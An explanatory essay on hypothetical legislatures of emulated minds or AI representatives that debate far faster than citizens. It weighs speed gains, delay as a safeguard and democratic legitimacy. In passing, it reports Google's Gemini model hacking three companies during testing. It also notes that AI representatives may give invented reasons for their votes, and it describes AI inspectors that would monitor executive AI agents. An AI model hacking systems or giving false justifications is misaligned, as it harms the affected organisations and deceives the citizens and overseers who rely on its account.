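# Assemblies of emulated or AI representatives that run faster than their citizens

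## What a fast assembly is and who has proposed one

A fast assembly is a legislature or council whose members deliberate many times faster than the citizens it answers to. The members would be software, either computer models of particular human brains or AI systems that argue and vote on people's behalf. Nobody has yet built such an assembly or emulated a human brain. The idea appears in one long book of forecasts, a few essays and a couple of forum threads, and most of the writers give it no more than a page or two.

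Proponents are drawn to fast assemblies because they could save time. A parliament can take months over one bill, much of it spent waiting for members to read, committees to meet and speakers to finish. Software might get through the same exchange in hours. Another motive is the fear that governments which hand their work to AI systems will soon act faster than any human chamber can check. But voters would still read and think at human speed. An assembly that runs a thousand times faster than a person gets through a year of argument in about nine hours, while most of its citizens are asleep or at work.

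### Members, speed and subjective time

An *emulation* is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The biological person is its *original*. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs by whatever means, and "emulation" for one that gets the same outputs by running the same internal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. A model that only reproduces how a senator voted last year could vote either way on a bill unlike last year's. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* illustrates the difference by contrasting a weather forecast, which goes wrong after a while because its approximations are coarse, with software that recreates the logic of an old games console and runs its games exactly as the console did.

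An *AI representative* is an AI that deliberates or votes on behalf of a person or constituency but is not a copy of anyone's brain. In practice, it is a language model instructed or trained to speak for someone else. A *member* is any emulation or AI representative that sits in a fast assembly.

The *speed ratio* is how many times faster than a biological human a member thinks. *Subjective time* is time as the member lives or works through it:

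subjective time = speed ratio × calendar time

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) calls an emulation with a speed ratio of 1,000 a "kilo-em" ("em" is his short form of "emulation"). For a kilo-em that never pauses, one calendar day lasts 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months, and a weekend lasts five and a half years. While a citizen spends an hour reading a summary of the debate, the debate goes on for another six weeks. A four-year term lasts 4,000 years.

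Human legislators can't think faster than the chemistry of their neurons allows. A parliament can spend money on more staff and committees, which helps with work that divides into parts but does little for an argument in which each speech answers the one before it. An emulation's thinking is a long calculation, so a computer that performs the steps ten times faster produces the same thoughts in a tenth of the time. Hanson assumes that the hardware for this costs roughly in proportion to speed, probably over a range of at least a million times above and below the human rate. Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay that owes much to Hanson's book, also describes people in software running perhaps thousands or millions of times faster.

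A fast assembly would need a great deal of computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale brain model needs about 10 exaFLOP/s (10^19 arithmetic operations a second) and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. If that is what it takes to run at ordinary human speed, and Hanson's proportionality holds, then one member at a speed ratio of 1,000 needs 10^22 operations a second, and an assembly of a hundred needs 10^24. The proportionality seems doubtful for present machines, because Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main bottlenecks are now memory capacity and the bandwidth of the links between processors, and adding processors does not by itself make the links faster.

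Signal delay limits how far apart the members of a fast assembly can be. Hanson estimates that kilo-ems, which run a thousand times faster than humans, must be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because signals have to arrive within a reaction time. This fits a human reaction time of a tenth of a second, since light travels 30 kilometres, or 15 each way, in a thousandth of that time. At a speed ratio of a million, the radius would shrink to 15 metres. A fast assembly of emulations that wants live debate would therefore have to run in one city, and perhaps in one building, so its machines could not be spread across several countries for safety.

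An emulation with a speed ratio of 1,000 lives through 1,000 days in one calendar day. It remembers a quarrel from month three, may change its mind in month nine, and ends the day nearly three years older. For an AI representative built on a language model, speed means how much text and how many rounds of argument it gets through in an hour. Between sessions it keeps only what its operator has stored for it.

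Some invented figures show how easily speed can be confused with the number of debates running at once. Suppose a model writes 50 words a second, while a person speaks 150 words a minute. The model is 20 times faster. If 500 such debates run side by side, they produce 10,000 times as much text as one human debate in the same time, but no single line of argument has gone through more than 20 times as many replies. Calling this chamber 10,000 times faster would therefore be misleading. The speed ratio is a loose measure for AI representatives, and it is least misleading when it counts replies that come one after another.

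### The proposals

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, asked readers of the forum LessWrong what should happen to democracy in a world of emulations. His post, *Ideas wanted*, starts from Hanson's economics of copyable minds. If one person can become a thousand, "one person, one vote" does little to settle how votes should be divided. Armstrong listed nine claimed benefits of democracy, including that it makes government legitimate and aligns rulers' interests with those of the ruled. He asked which of them could survive and which should, but did not propose a design.

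One reply proposed replacing elected leaders with a single representative built from people's memories, on the theory that rulers govern badly because they have shared so few of the experiences of the people they rule. Each conscious being would send in some of their memories. A person who has lived in poverty or lost a child, for example, would contribute the memory of it. The builders would merge duplicates, so a man who made a hundred copies of himself would add hardly more to the result than he would alone. This neatly addresses the problem of stuffing the electorate with copies. The proposal takes up a few short paragraphs and leaves open how anyone could merge memories into a working mind, who would choose among them, and whether the citizens could overrule the representative.

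The composite representative doesn't run at any particular speed either. Speed came up in the thread when a commenter asked whether an emulation running at ten times human speed should have ten votes, since four years of bad government would last forty years for it. Another commenter pointed out that this would give more power to the rich if emulations can buy speed. A third suggestion, which dealt only with copying, was to divide each person's vote among their copies so that the total number of votes never grows.

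Hanson's 2016 book forecasts a world of emulations but does not recommend it. He assumes that emulations are cheap and uses standard economics and social science to work out the consequences. Most of the population is fast, typically running at about a thousand times human speed (a "kilo-em"), and biological humans live comfortably at the margins. His account of politics is brief and rather bleak. Strong central rulers become more feasible, partly because a ruler can run faster than the ruled and fill positions of trust with short-lived copies of himself, called spurs. Giving all emulations equal votes "works badly" in his judgement. Votes weighted by speed seem feasible to him but would require intrusive monitoring. Shifting coalitions of clans, each made up of all the copies of one original, may dominate the politics of firms and cities. Some cities might instead bind themselves to decision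 markets, in which speculators bet on the effects of each policy.

So in Hanson's world, final decisions rest with fast rulers, blocs of copies or a market, and slow humans have little part in them. His proposal is by far the most fully worked out, and the least encouraging, because he expects the same advantage that a fast assembly would give its members to make strong rulers possible. He does describe a way such rulers could reassure wary citizens. Two emulations each put a spur into a sealed "safe", where one spur shows the other some secret evidence, and only a yes or a no comes out. The doubter learns whether a copy of himself found the case convincing, without learning what the case was.

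Karnofsky's essay describes something closer to representation, but for a single person. Digital people, as he calls them, could make temporary sped-up copies of themselves to study and discuss a hard question, and the copies would then summarise their findings for the person they came from. With a constituency in that person's place, the arrangement would start to look like a fast assembly. But a constituency would differ greatly from that person, who shares the copies' memories up to the day of the copying and can speed up too.

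Nathan Helm-Burger's *Constituency-sized AI congress?* (2024) proposes using language models instead of emulations. Everyone in a constituency would have a personal debate agent, trained on that person's preferences and values. The agents would "debate tirelessly at superhuman speed" in search of compromises that leave everyone better off. After a set amount of debate, the constituents would vote on the final proposals. The proposal is only a few sentences long, and Helm-Burger says he had neither researched the idea nor thought about it for long.

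In the replies to the post, one commenter observed that people want cheap housing and also want nobody to build near them, so an agent that bargains well for its owner will often have to act against something the owner has said. The bargains would also be so complicated that the owner could hardly check them. Helm-Burger answered that people could tell their agents to be blunter and less strategic. That may be so, but a blunt negotiator would presumably get less, and people with blunt agents would lose ground to neighbours with more strategic ones. Helm-Burger also imagined trying the scheme on small, politically polarised groups first.

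Another reply, from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, is harder to answer. He thought the idea wasn't ambitious enough, because democracy at its best involves learning more and perhaps changing one's mind, as well as compromising. In Helm-Burger's congress, the agents would do the arguing. Even if they learned something from it, their owners would still hold their original views, and would then have to vote on a proposal without having gone through the reasons for it.

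Liat Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, also gives each citizen an agent, but this one reads every bill and votes on it according to its owner's opinions, ethical intuitions and views on how to share out resources. Lavi wants to return to direct democracy, which she thinks fails in large societies because nobody has time to study all the legislation. She describes no debate among the agents, so her proposal speeds up reading and voting but not deliberation. The owner decides how much freedom the agent has and can step in to vote in person. Each citizen therefore formally keeps the last word on every bill, but would have to be attentive to use it if the agents could dispose of a session's bills in an afternoon.

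Lavi's paper is short, and she says the model is deliberately simplified, but unlike Helm-Burger she discusses objections. Her scheme depends on someone fixing the errors and biases of language models, a problem she sets aside. To guard against populism, she wants separate procedures for legislative decisions of different orders, much as constitutions are harder to amend than statutes. Her most pressing worry is that only people in power could install the system, and installing it would mean giving up that power. She has no solution, and says her only reply is a version of Pascal's wager: if nobody develops the model, nobody will ever adopt it. She credits the idea to a 2018 talk, which she lists under the name Gudiño, though her link leads to César Hidalgo's TED talk *A bold idea to replace politicians*.

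In *Liberty by Design*, Jordan Fisher (2025) keeps humans as the legislators. He fears that the executive branch of the United States will automate itself while Congress does not. In the chapter *Rapid fire governance*, he proposes giving every member of Congress AI systems as strong as the executive's, backed by equal computing power and by authority to cut off funding for the executive's machines. These systems would be automated inspectors that see every input, output and chain of reasoning of the AI agents doing the executive's work, and report to the legislators. Fisher presents them as successors to the inspectors general, officials whom Congress placed inside federal agencies under a 1978 act but let the executive appoint.

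Fisher proposes speeding up oversight. Elections would stay as they are, voters would keep their current representatives, and humans would remain, in his words, "at the helm". He argues that speed matters because, when AI systems carry out the orders, a month's delay could amount to years of democratic subversion. Taken literally, even two years in a month is a speed ratio of 24. In an earlier chapter, he writes that AI can think a thousand times faster than any human, which would make a month equivalent to 83 years.

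In the same chapter, Fisher loosely sketches an idea that is closer to a fast assembly. Citizens with spare time would meet in assemblies, write down what they value and why, and train an open-source AI on what they wrote. AIs from different towns or countries would exchange ideas and help their human curators look for common ground, and the citizens would refine their stated values in response to these exchanges. Fisher warns at the start of the chapter that some of its ideas are bad and that he rejects some of them, so it would be unfair to hold him to the details.

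None of these writers describes a complete fast assembly. Armstrong and Hanson describe fast minds governing other copyable minds. Lavi leaves out the debate, and Fisher leaves out the fast legislators. Helm-Burger comes closest, with a body that deliberates at machine speed for people who live at human speed, but he gave it only a few sentences. None of the five works out the design that the phrase "emulated legislature" most naturally suggests, in which emulations of trusted people represent a biological public.

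### What exists in late 2026

The most advanced brain model anyone has connected to a body is of a fruit fly. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly's central brain, based on a map of a real fly's wiring, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each model neuron just adds up its inputs, loses a little of the total over time, and fires when the total is high enough. The model could still predict which neurons respond to particular sensations and identify pathways behind feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual fly body made by other researchers, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

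Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the program more carefully than the announcement does. The program runs in steps of 15 milliseconds. When something touches the virtual fly, such as sugar on a leg, the matching sensory neurons activate, and activity spreads through the brain model. The program then reads a small number of neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body in a living fly, turns their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "groom", and passes these to controllers already trained to move like a fly. The movement changes what the fly senses in the next step.

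Those controllers are the weak point. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team made a similar point by connecting a simulation of a nematode worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and using machine learning to train the pair until they walked. A convincing walk is therefore poor evidence that the brain behind it belongs to a fly. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, accepts that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

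In September 2026 Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus released a better map, which covers a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, puts it at over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections. Within days programmers were using it to play video games, though in one demonstration the fly's network steered Super Mario into walls. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find. He found that most of them did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

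A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly model. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse is a cubic millimetre, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007 per cent of the whole. An emulation needs more than wiring, and no team has yet recorded the activity of a whole brain neuron by neuron in any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons. In November 2026 The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) described a five-year plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists have yet to collect, and noted doubts about whether it is feasible. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, written after a year's research, says a human brain will probably run on a computer within "the next few decades", but rules out the next few years.

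Eon acknowledges that its emulated fly largely lacks learning, hormonal change and the brain's ability to rewire itself. Of the limitations Eon lists, this one matters most for a legislature, because an emulated politician with the same gaps could not remember the previous day's debate or be permanently persuaded by an argument.

AI representatives need no such breakthrough. A language model can already read a bill, write a speech about it and answer another model's objection within seconds, but there is little evidence that it can speak for anyone. In early 2025 Lavi found tools that help people deliberate, such as Polis, where participants vote on one another's short statements, and the Habermas Machine, which uses a language model to help a group reach agreement. Both require people to take part themselves. Lavi also found political "digital twins", made by Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues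 in 2024, but their only information about the citizens they represented was a short list of demographic traits and choices between pairs of policies. Since then a few small trials, including Habermolt, have let AI agents deliberate for absent people, but none has had any public power.

Even optimists put emulated members decades away, and everything written about them is theoretical. A council could seat AI representatives within about a year if it cared little how well they represented anyone. Whoever sets up either kind of assembly will have to work out whether it can be accountable to people who cannot keep up with it.

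## Deciding whether speed would help, and how much

The faster an assembly runs, the harder it is for its citizens to follow, so a designer needs a good reason for each increase in speed. Most proponents argue that everything the assembly has to deal with is getting faster too.

### The case for speed

Software can do damage within seconds, long before a human chamber has put the matter on its agenda. Fisher's warning that a month's delay could equal years of abuse is specifically about Congress's power to suspend payment for the executive's computing. But suspending payment is a yes-or-no vote, and Congress could settle the procedure years in advance. The warning is therefore a good argument for a quick way to stop the executive's machines, but a much weaker one for quick lawmaking in general.

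In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) consider a future society that humans share with digital minds. They argue that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property continue at their historical intervals, but on digital timescales, an ordinary human life would contain an implausibly large number of them. Suppose a country has one such upheaval every 50 years. At a speed ratio of 1,000, it would have one every 18 days. A person who lived to 80 would go through 1,600 of them, and 16 would happen during the 300 days it might take to pass a bill.

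Bostrom and Shulman conclude that people would need "ultra-stable peace" and equally stable social and economic protections, and they suggest that AI systems might enforce permanent treaties and constitutions. If they are right, the basic rules should change very rarely relative to the speed of digital minds. A legislature running at digital speed might add to the upheaval if it could rewrite those rules every day.

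An assembly could also use its speed to examine a bill far more thoroughly without changing the date of the vote. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon imagines an arms race in which one side is four years ahead, as she says the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If the leader has emulations that run at 1,000 times human speed, its four years become 4,000 years in which to design safety measures. She has researchers in mind, but the same calculation would apply to representatives.

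### Where the time goes

A higher speed ratio shortens only the time members spend reading, drafting, arguing and bargaining over a law. It does not shorten the wait for evidence from the world, such as the results of a pilot scheme or a year's tax returns. Nor does it shorten the wait for citizens, who have to hear about a proposal, form a view of it, and answer a consultation or vote.

Suppose a hypothetical bill needs 300 days: 60 for discussion, 150 waiting for evidence and 90 waiting for citizens. At a speed ratio of 1,000, the discussion takes 86 minutes instead of 60 days. The waits still take 240 days, so the bill is finished in just over 240 days, about 1.25 times as fast. Raising the speed ratio to a million would save less than another hour and a half.

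Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who worried about how little a program gains when only part of it can run on many processors at once. If *p* is the share of the total time that goes on discussion and *s* is the speed ratio, then

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

The gain stays below 1 / (1 − *p*) however large *s* becomes. For the invented bill, *p* is 0.2, so the gain stays below 1.25.

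| Share of time spent on discussion | Gain at speed ratio 10 | Gain at 100 | Gain at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first modest increase in speed. At a speed ratio of 10, the invented bill takes 246 days, and raising the ratio to 1,000 saves only six more days. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out that computing power has to rise with speed, although memory hardly does. Saving those six days would therefore require machines about a hundred times as powerful. The whole debate would use no more computing, since the machines would finish it in a hundredth of the time, but somebody would have to own or rent them.

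Members could sometimes use a computer model of the bill's effects in place of evidence that is slow to arrive, but the model does not speed up when they do. Salamon considers it an advantage that computers would seem slower to sped-up emulations, because this would help the emulations keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. For a legislature it would be a nuisance, since members running at 1,000 times normal speed would experience an hour-long simulation as a wait of about six weeks.

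If the members kept running at 1,000 times human speed during the waits, the 240 days would last them 657 years, and they would age and change their minds in that time. Their operator would have to pause them or slow them down, which Hanson expects could be done by moving an emulation to different hardware. A practical fast assembly would probably work for a few minutes or hours at a time and spend most of the year switched off.

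The calculation covers a single bill, and a chamber that handles many bills can gain more. Suppose a chamber debates one bill at a time, for 60 days each, and so gets through six a year. At a speed ratio of 1,000 it could get through about 6,000, although each would still need 240 days to become law. That helps if the chamber has a long queue of uncontroversial bills. However, a human parliament can also shorten its queue by setting up more committees, and citizens of the faster chamber would have a thousand times as much debate to read. A chamber that already debates while it waits for evidence gains less than the formula predicts, because some of its debate time wasn't delaying the bill.

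In a faster world the waits would shrink too, and Hanson's figure of 1,000 assumes such a world. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he said he expects an economy of emulations to double about once a month. At roughly 1,000 times human speed, one doubling would take a subjective century, after which he thinks an emulation's mind would be too fragile to compete with younger ones. He estimates that today's economy doubles every 15 years, for which the same rule would give a speed ratio of about seven. The rule concerns careers and isn't a sound basis for setting a legislature's speed, but it shows how heavily the factor of 1,000 depends on an economy that grows 180 times faster than today's.

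### Decisions that gain most

Drafting is a good candidate for speeding up because it consists almost entirely of reading, writing and checking. An essay in the magazine Noema compares writing laws to writing software and suggests borrowing continuous integration, in which many programmers work on the same code at once and merge their changes quickly. Merging 500 amendments into a bill is a similar problem. Software can find two amendments that change the same clause, but amendments to different clauses may defeat each other's purpose, and somebody has to think about every such pair. 500 amendments make nearly 125,000 pairs, which fast members could work through in a day or so.

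Fast members could also search for compromises, as Helm-Burger wanted his debate agents to do. How much this helps depends on why the parties disagree. If they haven't found a deal that suits them all, trying thousands of possible deals is useful. But Bostrom and Shulman think AI is better suited to enforcing agreements than to reaching them, because parties sometimes fail to agree when each side uses threats to hold out for more and hopes the other will give way first. Running the members faster lets them exchange more threats in an hour. Bostrom and Shulman think AI systems that can credibly bind a party to its commitments might discourage such tactics, but that remedy doesn't depend on speed.

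Speed helps a great deal in an emergency when the facts are already known. Suppose a government needs half a day to establish the facts and a human chamber then needs four and a half days to agree on a response. Discussion takes up 90 per cent of those five days, so a speed ratio of 1,000 would cut the total to a little over half a day.

Emergencies often begin long before lawmakers learn of them. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, mentions that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during testing in May 2026, as Google later revealed. If lawmakers learn of such an event only when the developer announces it, a faster debate cannot recover the time already lost. They would do better to require developers to report such events promptly.

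At the other extreme, speed would barely help an assembly reform primary schools, because the effects of such a reform take years to appear in the children.

### Clocks and cables

Speed ratios are hard to picture, so here is how some of them affect familiar periods and how far apart members can be and still hold a conversation.

| Speed ratio | One calendar hour | One calendar day | A four-year term | Greatest distance for conversation |
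|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | 10 days | 40 years | 2,000 km |
| 100 | 4 days | 100 days | 400 years | 200 km |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 2.7 years | 4,000 years | 20 km |
| 1,000,000 | 114 years | 2,700 years | 4 million years | 20 m |

The distances follow from the speed of light in glass. Take 0.2 seconds as the longest pause that still feels natural between a question and its answer. For a member at 1,000, a pause of 0.2 subjective seconds is 0.2 milliseconds of calendar time. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, hence 40 kilometres in 0.2 milliseconds, and it has to go out and come back. That leaves 20 kilometres each way. In general:

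greatest distance = 20,000 km / speed ratio

At human speed the formula gives 20,000 kilometres, or halfway round the Earth, so people on opposite sides can just about talk naturally. Hanson's limit of 15 kilometres for a speed ratio of 1,000 is close to the formula's result for that ratio. Real cables bend, and the equipment along them adds delays, so the practical limit is somewhat lower.

This limit applies only to live conversation. Two members running at 1,000 times human speed on opposite sides of the world would wait a little over three subjective minutes for a signal to make the round trip, which hardly matters if they are exchanging written speeches. The delay matters even less to AI representatives built on language models. If a model takes ten seconds of calendar time to write a speech, a signal delay of a fifth of a second adds two per cent. So if the members debate in writing,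 a designer can spread the machines across several countries rather than keep them all in one place where one party could seize them.

Delay might still divide such an assembly. *Henson On Ems*, a post on Hanson's blog, raises the question of how much delay a culture can tolerate before it breaks up into smaller units. It cites the Roman Empire as a case where failing communications contributed to the breakup. In an assembly spread over three sites, members at the same site could chat, while members at different sites exchanged letters. The parties might end up matching the sites.

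### Slowness as a safeguard

A good deal of political tradition treats delay as a protection, though the discussion so far has treated it as a drawback. Many constitutions deliberately require delay, for instance by making a legislature pass an amendment twice with an election in between. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", with the people having an impulse first and the government then responding to it. A public needs days or weeks to form an impulse about anything complicated. An assembly that finishes sooner is responding to something else, perhaps its members' prediction of what the public will come to think.

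Delay gives opponents time to organise and journalists time to find out who wrote a clause. It also lets mistakes come to light before the next decision builds on them. A fast assembly still needs this last protection because, although it can repeal a bad law as quickly as it passed one, it first has to learn that the law is bad, and its speed doesn't make the evidence arrive sooner. If the assembly from the earlier example debated each bill for 86 minutes and put it into force at once, it could pass 2,500 laws in the 150 days before any evidence arrived about the first.

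Speed also doesn't make decisions wiser. A chamber that can act within an hour can make a foolish decision just as quickly, and people lose whatever protection its slowness gave them.

The reply is that delay also favours whoever is already acting, because a legislature that is slow to start a harmful programme is also slow to stop one that somebody else has started. If the executive's AI systems are spying on journalists, they will continue while the legislature deliberates. Delay used to work tolerably well as a safeguard because the parties it restrained were about as slow as the legislature. If one branch of government becomes a thousand times faster and another does not, the slower branch's delay lets the faster one act unchecked for longer.

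Both arguments have force, and a designer can partly satisfy them by letting the assembly stop things faster than it can start them. The assembly could suspend an activity within hours, but any new power or duty it created would take effect only after weeks of calendar time. The payment cut-off in *Rapid fire governance* is an example of a power to suspend. Suspending a hospital's software or a pension payment can do as much harm as any new law, so a suspension should expire automatically after a few days unless a slower body renews it.

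The rules must also state their delays in calendar time. Requiring three readings on three separate days doesn't protect citizens if the days are measured in the members' subjective time, because members running at 1,000 times human speed can finish all three in under five minutes. A delay of thirty calendar days gives citizens the full thirty days however fast the members think.

### Choosing the lowest speed that does the job

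A designer can work out how much speed a decision needs from three durations, which should come from records of similar decisions where these exist.

1. Set the deadline, *D*: the number of calendar days after which the decision would come too late to be useful.
2. Add up the waits, *W*, for evidence and for citizens, including any delay that the rules impose on purpose.
3. Estimate the discussion, *T*, in days at human speed, after shortening it by ordinary means such as extra committees and drafts prepared in advance.
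4. Calculate the lowest speed ratio that meets the deadline:

lowest speed ratio = T / (D − W)

If the invented bill has to pass within 250 days, the required speed-up is 60 / (250 − 240), or 6. For the emergency, with half a day of fact-finding, four and a half days of discussion and a deadline at the end of the first day, it is 9. A required speed-up of 1 or less means a human chamber is fast enough. If the figure is in the thousands, the deadline leaves only minutes for debate, and an automatic cut-off that the legislature has approved beforehand would probably do better than any assembly.

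When the waits alone are as long as the deadline, no speed ratio is high enough, and the designer has to do the slow work early or postpone the deadline by slowing down whatever the assembly is trying to govern. LawAI argues for early work through "radical optionality", in which governments avoid overregulating for now but rapidly build the institutions, channels of information and legal powers they might need later. Bostrom and Shulman similarly think that institutions able to regulate dangerous AI innovations may have to exist early in the transition to advanced AI, if not before it. LawAI also argues that if developers paused work on more powerful systems, governments would gain time to work out how to control them. A pause needs rivals to agree to it or somebody to enforce it, which may be harder than buying faster computers, but it gives more time to citizens as well as their representatives.

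The estimates will be rough, so the assembly should run somewhat faster than the calculated speed, perhaps at 12 where the formula gives 9. It should return to its ordinary speed after the vote.

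## Setting the standard of legitimacy

At a speed ratio of 12, an assembly would complete four and a half days of debate in nine hours, and citizens who slept through it would wake up to a new law. They might reasonably ask why they should obey it. Fritz Scharpf writes in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) that an argument for a government's legitimacy must establish a moral duty to obey its decisions, even for people who would have preferred different ones. He divides such arguments into two kinds, and Vivien Schmidt has added a third. Both wrote about human governments, chiefly the European Union, so applying their criteria to fast assemblies requires inference.

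### Input, output and throughput

Scharpf takes his two kinds of legitimacy from Abraham Lincoln's description of democracy as government by the people and for the people. Decisions have *input legitimacy* ("by the people") when they come from what the constituents authentically want, so that people who obey the law are in a sense obeying themselves. Decisions have *output legitimacy* ("for the people") when they serve the common interest, above all by solving problems that people cannot solve alone, through markets, or by voluntary cooperation.

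Scharpf argues that input legitimacy is not enough on its own. When a majority outvotes a minority, the minority has a duty to obey only if the majority gives some weight to the minority's welfare, and a hostile majority gives it none. Output legitimacy therefore has to include limits on what a government may do, such as individual rights, independent courts, and ways for voters to hold office-holders to account. This is more demanding than "good results", which is what people often use the term to mean.

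Earlier theorists largely treated the daily work of governing, between what citizens put in and what they get out, as a black box. Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, calls the quality of this work *throughput legitimacy* and judges it by whether the process is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. Transparency alone doesn't ensure accountability, which also requires a particular forum to scrutinise officials, as the European Parliament scrutinises European Commissioners. A fast assembly could publish every word of its debates and still be unaccountable if nobody had both the job of questioning its members and the time to do it.

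An assessor could turn the three criteria into questions about any decision of a fast assembly:

- Input: can citizens trace the decision to something they asked for or authorised, and would the members have decided differently if citizens had wanted something else?
- Throughput: could an outsider find out how the members reached the decision, question them about it, and raise an objection before the vote?
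- Output: did the decision deal with the problem better than a slower body would have done, without violating anyone's rights or favouring the members and whoever runs their computers?

The case for speed rests mostly on output legitimacy, since a fast assembly can meet a deadline that a parliament would miss. Speed does the most harm to throughput legitimacy, but it also puts input legitimacy in doubt, because members may spend years of subjective time on questions that had never occurred to their constituents. The assembly's mandate should settle whether members then act as delegates, who follow their constituents' instructions, or as trustees, who use their own judgement.

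Schmidt thinks good policies can partly make up for a lack of participation, and participation for mediocre policies. Throughput, the quality of the procedure, works differently. A good procedure does little to reconcile the public to bad policies or to having no say, but an oppressive, incompetent, corrupt or biased one discredits both the policies and the participation. She doesn't list speed among these faults, but if a procedure runs too fast for citizens to follow, they can't tell whether it has any of them.

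*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) describes a survey experiment that compared public views of decisions by politicians, decisions by algorithms, and a hybrid in which politicians chose among an algorithm's suggestions. Respondents judged that demanding forms of algorithmic decision-making were illegitimate for EU policy. The experiment predates today's language models, so opinions may have changed. It also measured whether people regarded a procedure as legitimate, which is different from whether they had a duty to obey, since people could approve of an assembly that has no right to rule them.

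### Three ways of being unable to follow

Citizens who complain that they can't follow a fast assembly could mean that too much is said, that the debate ends before they can act, or that the reasoning is too hard to understand. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

If one member is always speaking, at roughly 150 words per subjective minute, an assembly running 1,000 times faster than its citizens produces 150,000 words every calendar minute and 72 million in an eight-hour day. A citizen who reads for an hour at about 250 words a minute covers 15,000 words, or one word in 4,800. Reading all of that day's debate would take the citizen 600 days at eight hours a day.

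Ordinary parliaments also produce more than most people want to read. At human speed, the same chamber would produce 72,000 words a day, and an hour of reading would cover about a fifth of them. At a speed ratio of 12, an hour would cover one word in 58.

How much citizens have to read depends on how much the members say. A chamber running at 1,000 times human speed could hold a normal day's debate in 29 seconds and then stop. The transcript would be the usual 72,000 words, which a citizen could read in under five hours. But if the law took effect at once, it would be in force before the citizen had finished the first page.

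A good 15,000-word summary lets a citizen follow the eight-hour debate in an hour of reading. During that hour, though, an assembly still in session says another nine million words and may pass the bill. Only a delay in calendar time can give the citizen time to think the matter over, talk to a neighbour or find others who object. A delay without a summary does little about the amount there is to read, since reading for an hour a day over thirty days would still cover only one word in 160 of a single day's debate.

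AI summaries also tend to lose uncommon views and make people sound more united than they were, Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*. In one hypothetical example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern its effect on a particular immigrant neighbourhood. The summary folds them into a vague category called "community impact" or drops them, and nobody can easily tell. The compression in a fast assembly would be far more severe. If a summary keeps one word in 4,800, a ten-minute speech gets about a third of a word, so most speeches will be left out and somebody has to decide which ones to include.

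Weinberg suggests showing participants how a system categorised their contributions and letting them flag mistakes. Fast members could easily check the summary this way, since a member running at 1,000 times human speed could read all 15,000 words in under four seconds. The summary is not meant for them, but members on the losing side would have strong reason to complain if it left out their best argument.

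Reasoning that citizens cannot follow is a different problem, and it may take different forms in emulated and AI members. A human should be able to understand any single step in an emulation's argument. After three subjective years on one subject, however, emulated members might have their own vocabulary and many points they no longer bother to argue, as specialists do. An outsider with enough time and patience could presumably learn to follow them.

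An AI representative built on a language model could have the reverse problem. Its speeches might be clear while the calculation that determined its vote remained obscure, and they might not give the real reason for the vote. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025) describes a similar risk when humans have to justify an automated decision. If they don't understand how the system reached it, they may make up a plausible reason afterwards, and the explanation becomes "deceptively justificatory". Human politicians also make up reasons for their decisions afterwards.

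| Problem | A short summary | A delay before the decision takes effect | AI systems that read for citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much is said | Helps, if someone can check it | Helps a little | Helps |
| It is over before citizens can act | Does not help | Helps | Does not help without a delay |
| The reasoning is beyond them | May hide the problem | Helps if outsiders can learn the reasoning | May help, but citizens have to trust the systems |

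### Must citizens understand their government?

The best-known argument that they must, at least where software is involved, comes from Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*. By "algocracy" Danaher means a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind public decisions, and so shape how people can take part. He doesn't mean that machines have seized power. His argument is short:

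1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. Reliance on algorithms is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher is concerned with opacity, meaning that people may be unable to understand a system even when it is entirely open. He distinguishes this from hiddenness, the more familiar worry about the secret collection and use of personal data. He models his argument on David Estlund's case against "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund holds that even if experts would decide better, they must justify their rule with reasons that the people under it can understand.

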